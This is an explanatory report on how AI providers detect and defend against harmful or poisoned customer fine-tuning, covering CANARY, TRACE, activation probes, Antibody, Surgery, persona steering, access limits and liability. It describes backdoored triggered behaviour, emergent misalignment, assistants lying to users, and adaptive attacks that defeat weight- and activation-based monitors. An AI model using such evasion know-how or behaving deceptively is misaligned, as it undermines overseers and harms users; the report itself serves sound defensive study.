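A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because a model uses the same numbers to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations, h, as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

f = top-k(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first half, the encoder, calculates a strength for every feature and keeps only the k strongest. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of those features to approximate the original activations. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make ĥ as close as possible to h.

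Suppose a model's activations on a customer's message are (3.1, 3.9), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If it can use only one feature, the closest match is the third at a strength of about 5, which gives (3, 4). The feature comes without a label, but a researcher might call it "returns" if it is most active on messages about unwanted purchases.

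### CANARY

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model, apart from changes in style. The method needs the base model, the fine-tuned model, an autoencoder trained on the base model's activations, and 10 to 30 prompts about the subject of the fine-tuning. The prompts need no labels, and neither model has to generate an answer.

1. Send each prompt x through both models and record the activations at its last token, in a layer near the middle.
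2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's to get the change, Δh.
3. Pass Δh through the encoder, set the features that mostly reflect style to zero, and decode the rest to get Δĥ.
4. Calculate the score S(x) = ‖Δĥ‖², the squared length of the remaining change, and average it over the prompts.

Parekh finds the style features by exaggerating the difference between the two models and noting which features this suppresses most. Suppose the change on one prompt consists of a formatting feature at strength 4, a medical feature at strength 1 and a recklessness feature at strength 2. If their directions are at right angles and have length one, the score is 4² + 1² + 2² = 21 with formatting included and 5 without it. Removing style should keep the shoe shop from getting a high score just because its staff write short paragraphs.

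The provider compares the average score with the scores of models fine-tuned on harmless data. Parekh's threshold is two standard deviations above the harmless average. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them will exceed it. The real rate could be much higher if the comparison models don't resemble the customer's. For example, a threshold based on medical assistants might not suit an assistant that sells shoes.

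In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 at every percentage. A method that amplifies differences between the two models' outputs detected nothing until 7.5% of the data was harmful. CANARY's AUROC was about 0.5 for models trained on a harmless legal persona or on random text, so it wasn't simply reacting to any fine-tuning.

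The gap in score between harmful and harmless models was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data and only slightly larger, 3.67, with 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share of harmful data, which would make the second gap about 20 times the first. The score may therefore partly reflect some other difference between the two groups of models.

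CANARY was less accurate in two other cases. Its AUROC was about 0.82 on SmolLM2-1.7B, whose scores varied much more after harmless training. It was between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh fine-tuned the Qwen model by training only a LoRA adapter (a small set of weights), which limits how far the activations can move. The second result matters for any provider that uses LoRA. The AUROC stayed at 0.95 or higher in two deliberate attempts at evasion.

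### TRACE

A method called TRACE compares weight updates without running the model. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune three banks of reference models from the same base: one to comply with harmful requests, one to refuse them, and one for ordinary chat, mathematics and programming. They then average the updates in each bank. The average for the compliance bank is the typical harmful update, μ_C, and the mean of the other two averages is the typical harmless update, μ_N.

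TRACE then looks for the mixture of the two that comes closest to the customer's update:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with γ_C and γ_N at least zero

The score is the harmful share of the mixture, s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). In a model with only two weights, the typical harmful update might be (3, 1) and the harmless one (1, 3). A customer's update of (1.5, 2.5) is 0.25 × (3, 1) + 0.75 × (1, 3), so its score is 0.25. If longer training doubled the update to (3, 5), both coefficients would double and the score would stay the same. Real updates never fit exactly, so TRACE chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error.

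The score rises with the share of harmful rows, but it isn't an estimate of that share. Bao and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the rank correlation between the score and the harmful share was at least 0.986 in each. The correlation was also high in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights (0.994 and 0.960).

The best control for TRACE resembles the educational version of the insecure code. Each pair of models trained on the same harmful requests, with all other data and settings identical, but one model learned to comply and the other to refuse. The scores rose only for the models that learned to comply, so TRACE was detecting what the model learned to do and not just the subject of the requests.

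Most of these training files had only 100 examples each. Bao and colleagues also tried files of 10,000 examples, up to 10% of them harmful, without changing the reference banks. The rank correlation was 0.979 for a Llama model and 0.992 for a Qwen model. One of the harmful shares they tested was 0.5%, the same as in the shop's file with ten planted rows. But they tested only three models for each share, too few to show how often a provider would catch such a file.

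A model with a low TRACE score can still be unsafe. Across all the models tested, higher scores went with more successful attacks on refusals. But among models with the same kind and amount of training, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.52, depending on the base model. If the shop's polite replies weakened its assistant's refusals, the weight update might still look like ordinary training, so TRACE could pass a model that fails a refusal test.

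### CANARY on TRACE's tests

Bao and colleagues ran both methods on the same models and got much lower figures for CANARY than Parekh had. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the four base models:

| Share of harmful data | TRACE, against harmless training | CANARY, against harmless training | TRACE, against matching refusals | CANARY, against matching refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.548 | 0.843 | 0.553 |
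| 2% | 0.843 | 0.573 | 0.955 | 0.575 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.650 | 0.998 | 0.605 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 0.740 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.735 | 1.000 | 0.760 |

In a file of 100 examples, 1% is a single harmful example, so TRACE's 0.718 at that share is better than it looks. But for harmful shares up to 10%, the tests included only ten models of each type per base model. Even if none of the 40 harmless models set off an alarm, the true false positive rate could be as high as 7%.

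The comparison isn't entirely fair to CANARY. Parekh had released no code, so Bao and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description, and their version differs from the original. Parekh passes the difference between the two models' activations through the encoder, while the rebuilt version encodes each model's activations separately and then subtracts the results. These can give different answers because the encoder keeps only the strongest features. The rebuilt version also chooses the style features differently.

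The test models also favoured TRACE, because Bao and colleagues used LoRA adapters on only two of the matrices in each layer, and Parekh had already found CANARY weaker with small adapters. Adapter size explains only part of the gap, since CANARY's AUROC with an adapter was still 0.847 at a 5% share in Parekh's tests, compared with 0.650 in Bao and colleagues' tests. TRACE also had reference models that had learned the behaviour it was meant to detect, while CANARY used no harmful examples.

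Even on models trained entirely on harmful answers, the rebuilt CANARY reached only 0.735. Either the reconstruction differs from the original in an important way, or the method works poorly on these models. Until someone tests Parekh's own code on these models, a provider shouldn't rely on the perfect scores from the smaller model.

### Harm outside the reference banks

TRACE was much less effective when the kind of harm differed from that in its reference models. Its AUROC stayed close to 1 when the harmful answers came from a collection that Bao and colleagues hadn't used for the reference banks. But it fell to 0.232 on models that produced toxic text only after a trigger. This is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because TRACE usually gave these models lower scores than harmless ones.

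Adding 24 reference models with the same triggered behaviour raised the average to 0.721, though results for the four base models ranged from 0.563 to 0.990. Adding only eight was not enough (about 0.35). This extra bank of reference models also slightly reduced accuracy on the original task, from 0.911 to 0.875 in the standard test. A provider could add a bank for every attack it knows about, but not for unpublished ones, and each bank takes work and may make the others less accurate.

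### Probes that monitor the model in use

A provider can also read activations after release, while people are using the model. A probe that does this is a small classifier that turns the activations on a prompt into a probability of harm. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

With activations h = (1.5, 0.5), learned numbers w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the sum w·h + b is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. The provider blocks the request or sends it for review if the probability is above a threshold the provider chooses.

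*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* uses such a probe to detect harmful requests disguised in ways that a model has learned from fine-tuning. The researchers built the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) for this and used it to test versions of Llama-3.1-70B. CIFR includes seven harmful fine-tunes, each with a different disguise, as well as six benign ones, which cover general questions, protein science and imitation of a stronger model, and 57 small ones that each cover a single exam subject.

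The researchers trained one probe on activations from eight fine-tuned models, four harmful and four benign. They kept three disguises out of the training data, including one of an entirely different type. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's moderation classifier, a separate Claude model that read the text, and the fine-tuned model itself, which they asked to judge whether its input was safe. The table gives each check's lowest and highest accuracy:

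| Check | Disguised harmful requests | Tests on benign fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | 0% to 0.2% | 65.9% to 99.8% |
| Separate model reading the text | 45.8% to 100% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87.4% to 99.9% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

The probe averaged 99.4% accuracy across the seven disguises, and its lowest score was on one of the three it hadn't seen in training. It was also at least 99.9% accurate on the protein models, a type of harmless customisation that had made the auditing agent suspicious. The fine-tuned model did fairly well when used to judge itself, but an attacker who chooses the training data could train it to give the wrong verdict.

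The tests on benign fine-tunes mixed ordinary prompts with plainly worded harmful requests, so their accuracy doesn't measure the false positive rate. The researchers describe the probe's false positive rates as "low to moderate". Even a low rate produces many false alarms on a busy model, so a provider would do better to look for unusual clusters of flags than to suspend the customer automatically.

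The probe needed varied training examples. A version trained only on plainly worded requests did poorly on disguised ones, but adding one type of disguise to the training data improved it greatly. The researchers also found that harm shows up along many directions in the model's activations. When they repeatedly removed the direction the probe used and trained a new probe on what remained, the first 100 directions all worked almost perfectly. A single probe may therefore miss harm that appears mainly along other directions.

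They did not test adaptive attackers, who would know about the probe and try to train the model to evade it. This is a serious gap, because a customer's data changes the same activations that the probe reads. They also did not test the probe against Davies and colleagues' approach, in which the harm lies only in a pattern across harmless-looking examples.

### Using these methods on frontier models

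None of the three methods has published results on customers' versions of a frontier model (one of the most capable current models). Their requirements also differ:

| Method | Preparation for each base model | Work for each customer's model | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | A sparse autoencoder and some harmless fine-tuned models | 10 to 30 prompts through both models | 2 billion weights |
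| TRACE | About 12 to 24 fine-tuned reference models | A comparison of weights | 32 billion weights |
| CIFR probe | Harmful and harmless fine-tuned models | A small calculation on each prompt | 70 billion weights |

Parekh considers models with at least 70 billion weights the most important open problem for CANARY. The GPT-4o experiments are encouraging, but they tested individual features rather than CANARY's score.

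A provider is better placed than outside researchers to prepare reference models, because it knows its own training settings and could use thousands of past jobs to learn what harmless fine-tuning normally looks like. Some of those jobs may have been harmful without anyone noticing, so the provider would have to check a sample. It would also have to train harmful models of its own as examples, and repeat this for each new base model.

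The computation needed is unlikely to be the main obstacle for these three methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, explains that probes add little computation because the model calculates its activations anyway. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown on a model with 501 billion weights from their company, Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra processor running the probe, output slowed by 0.6%. When both were set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a separate model reading the text caught 72.7%.

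Some other internal checks require much more computation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that requires training a complete reference model for every model audited, which could roughly double the computation for a small fine-tuning job.

The two company studies concern misuse of the provider's own model rather than models that customers have altered. Even without customers' changes, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. A customer's fine-tuning changes both the activations and the kinds of prompts people send, so a provider would need to retest its probes on a wide range of customers' models.

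Attackers may also adapt to a particular method. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on a model with 4 billion weights and several planted behaviours. One adaptation defeated the methods based on activations and outputs, another defeated those based on weights, and no method resisted both. These adaptations require control over the training procedure or the finished weights, which a fine-tuning service doesn't give its customers. The experiments don't show whether a customer could do the same through the data alone.

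Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and some of the apparent detections showed up in those models too. A provider should run the same kind of control before trusting an internal check, because a method can identify the topic of a customer's file without showing that the model learned anything harmful from it.

In their published descriptions of screening, OpenAI and Microsoft say they check the content of the data and the model's answers, but they don't mention reading weights or activations. Either company may do this without disclosing it, since the details could help attackers. No provider appears to have published a detection rate or a false positive rate for checks of the weights or activations of its customers' fine-tuned models.

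## What a provider can do besides rejecting a job

A provider with doubts about a customer's file can change how it trains on the file, or restrict who may fine-tune which models and how they may use them. Some changes to training have kept small models refusing harmful requests even when a fifth of the data was openly harmful. There is much less evidence that such changes work when the data looks harmless, and in one experiment a plausible safeguard doubled the rate of misaligned answers. Restricting access reduces the provider's risk, but it may lead honest customers to use open models instead, where nobody screens the fine-tuning data.

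These options matter because most flagged jobs come from honest customers. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, the auditing agent flagged about 106, of which about 100 were honest. If the provider can train safely on a suspicious file, it doesn't have to turn those customers away.

### Three changes to the training run

A provider can change the ordinary training objective, the sum of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over the customer's rows, in three ways, combined here in one formula:

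Σ wᵢ [−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)] + β Σ [−log p(rⱼ | hⱼ)] + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

- **wᵢ** sets how much row i counts. The provider can lower it for suspect rows, and a weight of zero removes the row.
- **hⱼ** and **rⱼ** are harmful requests and refusals that the provider mixes in as safety examples, and **β** sets how much they count.
- **θ₀** stands for the base model's weights and **θ** for the current ones. The last term penalises the distance between them, and **λ** sets how strongly.

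Limiting the distance also limits what an honest customer can teach the model. For example, if a model has a single weight θ that starts at 0, and the file's loss is ½(θ − 10)², ordinary training would move the weight to 10. With λ = 1, the weight moves only half as far, to 5, whether the file contains a returns policy or something dangerous.

Results also vary with the setup. An older defence called Lisa alternates between training on the customer's rows and on safety examples, and limits how far the weights move. *Antibody* reports that Lisa cut the share of harmful answers from 32% to 13% on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. *Surgery* trained an instruction-tuned version of that model with different settings and found that the share rose from 27% to 32% with Lisa.

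### Antibody

Antibody works in two stages. The provider prepares the base model once, before any customer uses it, and then reweights the rows in each customer's training run.

The preparation trains the model to refuse harmful requests and makes the refusals harder to undo. Its objective has three parts:

L_align(θ) + λₜ L_sharp(θ) + λᵣ L_refusal(θ′)

L_align is the ordinary loss on refusals. L_sharp measures how much a small change in the weights could reduce the loss on harmful answers:

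L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all φ within a distance ρ of θ

If L_sharp is small, harmful rows in a customer's file produce only small gradients at first, so they hardly move the model. The multiplier λₜ changes at every step to give this term only enough weight to keep reducing it. For L_refusal, the provider imitates the damage a bad file might do by moving the weights a short way towards harmful answers, to θ′, and trains the model to refuse from there too.

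During the customer's run, Antibody compares how likely the model is to give the customer's reply with how likely it is to give a standard refusal:

rᵢ = log [p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p(refusal | xᵢ)], wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The sum runs over the rows in one training step, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose a step contains two rows and τ is 1. In one row, the shoe shop's reply about laces is eight times as likely as a refusal. In the other, which a contractor planted, the harmful reply is a quarter as likely as a refusal. The weights are 8/8.25 and 0.25/8.25, or 97% and 3%, whereas ordinary training would weight the rows equally.

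The main tests used Llama-2-7B and files in which one row in five was harmful. The harmful rate is the share of answers to 699 malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged:

| Customer's task | Harmful rate, ordinary training | Harmful rate, Antibody | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 36.3% | 1.5% | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| Sorting news stories | 34.6% | 1.2% | 85.4 | 87.3 |
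| School mathematics | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Open-ended instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4 | 58.1 |

The last task is closest to the shop's because the model has to write free-form replies. On that task, almost a quarter of the answers were still harmful with Antibody. The task score also fell by 3.3 points, but chance could explain the drop because this was a single run with 105 test prompts. The model went through that file 100 times, compared with 20 for the other three.

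The researchers added the parts of Antibody one at a time on the mathematics task. The sharpness term reduced the harmful rate from 23.9% to 13.0%, the row weights reduced it to 4.4%, and the refusal term reduced it to 1.2%. The row weights lowered accuracy by about two points, from 16.0 to 13.8, but the finished method was still more accurate than ordinary training. An earlier defence called Booster scored higher on the customer's task, averaging 65.2 across the four tasks compared with Antibody's 63.5, but it left 19% of answers harmful.

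Row weights can only help when the base model would refuse the request. It wouldn't refuse to write ordinary code or continue a list of numbers, so the flawed code and subliminal data described earlier would probably keep their full weight. A harmless row can also lose weight if the base model gives its reply a low probability. If the base model's most likely answer is that returns are accepted for sixty days, the shop's replies saying thirty might get less weight than its replies about laces, even though the shop most needs the model to learn the thirty-day limit.

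### Surgery

Surgery changes only the customer's training run, so the provider doesn't need to prepare a new base model. It acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct much of their attention to one token, often the first, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

For each head h, Surgery measures the average attention to the sink on harmful requests with harmful answers, and subtracts the average on harmful requests with refusals. It then penalises every head for which the difference, d_h, is positive:

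customer's loss + (λ/|H|) Σ max(0, d_h)

Here |H| is the number of heads. A head that gives the sink 0.7 of its attention on harmful answers and 0.5 on refusals has a difference of 0.2 and adds to the penalty, while a head with the values reversed adds nothing. The provider supplies the harmful and refusing examples itself.

The evidence for penalising these heads is partly correlational. As the share of harmful data grew, more heads had a positive difference and the models gave more harmful answers. *Surgery* also tested switching off heads of each kind. According to its figure caption and conclusion, switching off the positive ones made the model safer, but one passage gives the opposite result, probably by mistake.

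On Llama-3-8B, Surgery reduced the harmful rate from about 23% to 8%, averaged over files with between 0 and 20% harmful rows. The rate also fell on a file with no harmful rows, from 15.1% to 5.5%. This result matters most for an honest shop whose polite replies weaken its assistant's refusals, because its file has no harmful rows for a weighting method to find. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65.6% to 68.7%, and training took about three minutes longer than the usual 11.

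How much accuracy customers lost depended on the task and the learning rate. Accuracy at sorting news stories fell from 90.3% to 88.6%. With a learning rate ten times lower than normal, Surgery left only 1.5% of answers harmful, but mathematics accuracy was 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training at that rate. With a rate ten times higher than normal, 23.3% of answers were harmful and the model could hardly do mathematics. Antibody's protection also weakened at high learning rates. A provider using either method would therefore need to limit the settings customers can choose.

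The tests of both methods measured whether models comply with harmful requests, so they don't show whether either method would stop an assistant from learning to lie about refunds. The harmful rows were also openly harmful, the kind that a moderation classifier finds most easily. For now, the methods look most useful as protection against bad rows that the classifier misses.

### Defences under stronger attacks

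Researchers who design a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on, so independent tests matter. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences of the kind used to prepare a base model, applying each to three open models with 8 billion weights. For each attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They didn't test Surgery, which acts during the customer's run, or Antibody, but they did test Booster, whose sharpness term has the same form as Antibody's except that Antibody's multiplier changes.

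None of the seven defences withstood the full set of attacks. Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model gives specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. With Booster, one of the defences, two of the models averaged within 0.04 of their undefended scores under malicious attacks. Two other defences cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, yet attackers could still make those models harmful.

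Some defences did much better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B.

A fine-tuning service falls between these two cases. Its customers can't alter the weights directly, and a file of nothing but harmful rows would probably fail the data check. But 64 steps is a short run. At 16 rows a step, one pass through the shop's 2,000 rows takes 125 steps. A provider could shorten runs or cap the number of passes, but honest customers would then get less training for their money.

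These results suggest that Antibody is less likely to withstand an attacker who can tune the settings, since the most similar defense did not. Antibody's row weights might still help, because they act during the customer's run, which the provider controls. Until someone attacks Antibody and Surgery this thoroughly, their published rates are better read as results against an attacker who doesn't adapt.

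### Steering away from a bad persona

Since some persona vectors track misaligned behaviour, a provider might try to steer a model away from the bad persona during training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tried this on models learning from bad medical advice, and misalignment increased. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from about 24% without steering to about 50% with it in Qwen2.5-7B, and from about 19% to 28% in the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

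Steering along a random direction of the same size left the rate at or below its starting point, so the increase was not a general effect of interfering with the model. The increase also held across three training runs for each model. In July, Nadaf gave the increase for the smaller model as 24% to 51% and said it came from a single run, so the later repetitions make it considerably more reliable.

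Nadaf's proposed explanation is that training compensates for the steering. For example, if the model can reproduce the bad advice only when its activation along the persona direction reaches 5, and the provider subtracts 3 at every step, the weights have to learn to produce 8. When the provider later turns off the steering, the activation rises to 8, and the model is worse than if the provider had not intervened.

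By the same arithmetic, steering towards the bad persona during training should leave less of it in the weights. If the provider adds 3, the weights only have to supply 2, and only that 2 remains once the steering stops. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this method, called preventative steering, and Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested what else it changes in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three open models on data that taught them to hallucinate (make up facts), while adding the hallucination vector. Hallucination weakened only moderately, and at least 70% of answers still showed it. But attacks on the models' refusals succeeded much less often. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the success rate fell from 61% to 22%.

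Preventative steering against sycophancy had mixed side effects on safety. On Llama, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while unsafe answers fell slightly on another. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on one test and didn't change on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences could be noise. Scores for general knowledge and coherence didn't reveal any of these changes, so a provider that steers would have to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

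A provider could also block the persona direction instead of pushing along it, but Nadaf's block, described earlier, also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. A harmless fine-tune under the same block still learned its task fully, which would be good for honest customers. Nadaf doesn't treat this as independent evidence, because the score for learning the task came from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Applying the block to the weight updates instead of the activations made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the block.

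The basic training method can matter as much as these additions. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA but only 0.3% when training updated all the weights. On bad medical advice, the instruction-tuned model became misaligned with either method (25% and 22%). Full training is also more expensive, and whether it protects against misalignment depends on what is in the customer's file.

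Drake and Eberstadt also tested inoculation, which adds an instruction to the training prompts so that the bad replies look requested. After training on insecure code, inoculation reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. But a model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the instruction, as Dubiński and colleagues found with GPT-4.1. The provider would also have to know which rows were bad before it could write a suitable instruction.

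Repairing the model after training seems harder. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the bad persona out of a fine-tuned model's weights, and none removed it. After one edit, the same small push in the activations as before still brought the behaviour back. Blocking the direction while the finished model wrote its answers removed about a third of the misalignment, too little to make an unsafe model fit for release.

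### Limits on who can fine-tune

A provider can also reduce risk without changing the training, by controlling who submits jobs and what they may do. Several of these limits are already in use:

| Limit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Verified identity | Not among the fine-tuning checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe |
| Approval by use case | Not among those checks either |
| Limits on data | In use: both companies reject some harmful data, and OpenAI removes certain images |
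| Limits on settings | Partial: customers can still choose some, such as the learning rate |
| Weaker models only | In use in effect: OpenAI offers GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models |
| Staged release | In use: Microsoft has a private preview for GPT-5 |
| Account-level monitoring | In use: OpenAI keeps logs by default |

The first two measures are proposals that neither company's published checks include, although either company may verify customers elsewhere, for instance when they open an account. Verifying identity would mainly make repeated attempts harder, because the provider could link attempts made from different accounts. It wouldn't help an honest shop whose contractor tampered with the data.

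Approving models for specific uses would help with files that look suspicious but have a legitimate purpose, such as the game studio's dialogue for a villain. A reviewer could approve that model on the condition that the studio uses it only in the game. An attacker could invent a studio, so approval only helps if the provider verifies the customer's story and later checks that the model's use matches it. OpenAI already has a similar review process for customers who want to switch off certain logs.

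A provider can limit what an attacker gains by offering only weaker models for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can remove GPT-4.1's refusals, but it won't give the model GPT-6's abilities. This restriction does little to protect people who rely on a misaligned assistant, because a weaker model can lie to them about a refund just as easily.

In a staged release, the provider makes a fine-tuned model available to a few people before everyone else. If the model did something visibly harmful in one of every 1,000 conversations, there would be a 39% chance of seeing it in the first 500 conversations and about a 95% chance in the first 3,000. This works for accidental misalignment, but an attacker who knows the trigger can wait until the trial ends to use it.

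A provider can monitor a customer's whole account for patterns that don't show up in a single request, such as a long series of coded messages to a model that is supposed to sell shoes. To do this, the provider has to look at many of the customer's prompts together, and many businesses don't want providers to keep their prompts.

### Monitoring confidential data

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Customers approved for zero data retention can have that content left out of the logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety systems for these customers examine each interaction separately, so they can miss some serious misuse that becomes visible only across several interactions.

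OpenAI previewed its answer, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer holds. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity. Its staff can't read the content even then, except for suspected images of child sexual abuse, as the law requires. A customer who appeals can choose to share more.

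According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Investigators can then review the retained data after an incident, but more confidential material has to be stored.

Private Safety Processing doesn't cover fine-tuning jobs. The announcement mentions only prompts and responses, and OpenAI's page on data controls lists both fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files as ineligible for zero data retention and for private retention with the new system. OpenAI keeps the data from a job until the customer deletes it. The usual interfaces for prompts and responses are eligible, but the page doesn't specify whether that includes prompts to a fine-tuned model.

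*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where a company stores private data, how long it keeps the data and what it does with them. OpenAI keeps the shop's 2,000 conversations on its systems until the shop deletes them, and uses them to train and check the shop's own model. It doesn't train its general models on them unless the shop agrees. Sharing of fine-tuning data is off by default, and OpenAI doesn't offer it to customers with zero data retention. OpenAI has also listed fine-tuning among the services that can process patient records under a special health agreement.

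If a provider keeps a customer's training file, it can check the file again when researchers publish a new attack, and any later investigation will have much more to work with. To protect confidentiality, it could instead keep only the risk scores and the audit report, as long as the report doesn't quote the customer's conversations at length. Confidentiality also limits how far a provider can use thousands of past jobs to learn what harmless fine-tuning looks like, since customers may not have agreed to that use of their data.

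The finished model is easier to monitor privately, because a probe needs the activations only while the model is processing a prompt and can produce a score without anyone storing the text. Investigating the score is harder, because under OpenAI's system the customer decides whether to share the content behind an alert, and a customer who planted the behaviour has a strong reason to refuse. OpenAI reserves the right to retain and read flagged content from particular customers to investigate severe risks, but it gives them written notice first, which would also warn an attacker.

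### Customers who leave

The case for restricting fine-tuning is strongest for the most capable closed models. An attacker who can't fine-tune them has to use something weaker. The provider also has fewer models to test and monitor, so its reviewers can spend longer on each job.

Rejecting a job may not stop an attacker, who can train an open-weight model without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues note that nobody can enforce defences during or after such training. All 21 open-weight models in their main tests, including those with added defences, scored at least 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness under the most effective attack. In a smaller test, training on 64 harmful examples brought a Llama model with 70 billion weights to 0.93. Hossain and colleagues also cite an estimate that the best open models are only several months behind closed ones, so a refusal may delay an attacker less than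 it seems to.

Honest customers can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but rules that drive them away can leave the public worse off. Suppose 1,000 honest customers fine-tune through a service, 5% of their models turn out unsafe, and the provider's checks catch half of those. Then 25 unsafe models reach users. If stricter rules drive away 400 of these customers, and they all train open models with the same failure rate and no checks, the service releases 15 unsafe models and the customers who left release 20. The total rises to 35, even though the provider itself releases fewer than before.

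If those 400 customers stopped fine-tuning and used better prompts instead, the total would be 15. Newer models may make this practical for many of them, but probably not for the specialist teams that Laurie Voss describes. Some could also have a company such as Microsoft fine-tune an open model for them, so a check would still be possible. Nobody seems to have published figures on where customers go when a provider restricts fine-tuning, so it's hard to tell whether a given restriction reduces harm or only moves it elsewhere.

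A provider is less likely to drive customers away if it matches its limits to the risk of each job. A shoe shop could train GPT-4.1 on its chat logs with capped settings and a defence such as Surgery running in the background, and it would probably never notice either. A customer who wants the newest model, unusual settings and no logs would have to explain why.

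## Who is liable for a fine-tuned model

If a fine-tuned model injures someone, the provider's contract may put most of the cost on the customer, but the contract doesn't bind the injured person. In the EU, new liability rules for software cover products released after December 8, 2026, and could make both the provider and the customer pay even if neither was careless. In the United States, where stricter rules are still only proposals, the injured person usually has to show that a company was careless or that its product was defective.

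Suppose the shoe shop, an existing OpenAI customer, fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in late December 2026 and puts its assistant online in January. The model has passed OpenAI's checks. A woman asks how to waterproof her boots, and the assistant tells her to spray them in a small bathroom with the door closed. She breathes in the fumes and needs hospital treatment for her lungs. The advice came from the training file, and it could have got there in three ways:

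- **A careless customer.** The shop's old chat logs contained it, and nobody at the shop read them or tested the model.
- **A malicious customer.** The shop's owner planted it to hurt people and built the file to pass the checks.
- **A poisoned supply.** A contractor who provided some of the logs planted it without the shop's knowledge.

### What the contract puts on the customer

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers, the customer is responsible for everything it uploads and for judging whether the output is accurate and suitable. It must also follow OpenAI's policies and not bypass its safety measures. Each side promises to indemnify the other, or cover the cost of certain claims by outsiders. OpenAI covers claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. The customer's promise is much wider and covers claims related to its application,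 content or breach of the agreement.

Later changes to OpenAI's terms wouldn't help the shop much. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records that OpenAI removed the word "defend" from the customer's promise in May 2026, but still describes the clause as making customers pay for outsiders' claims. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, OpenAI's own promise covers the model's output, but again only for intellectual property. That protection doesn't apply if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files.

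Suppose the woman wins $100,000 from OpenAI, and the shop paid OpenAI $4,000 in the previous year. Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI could try to recover the whole $100,000 from the shop, because the agreement's cap on liability doesn't apply to indemnities. If she instead won $100,000 from the shop, and the shop blamed OpenAI's checks, the shop could recover at most $4,000 from OpenAI unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

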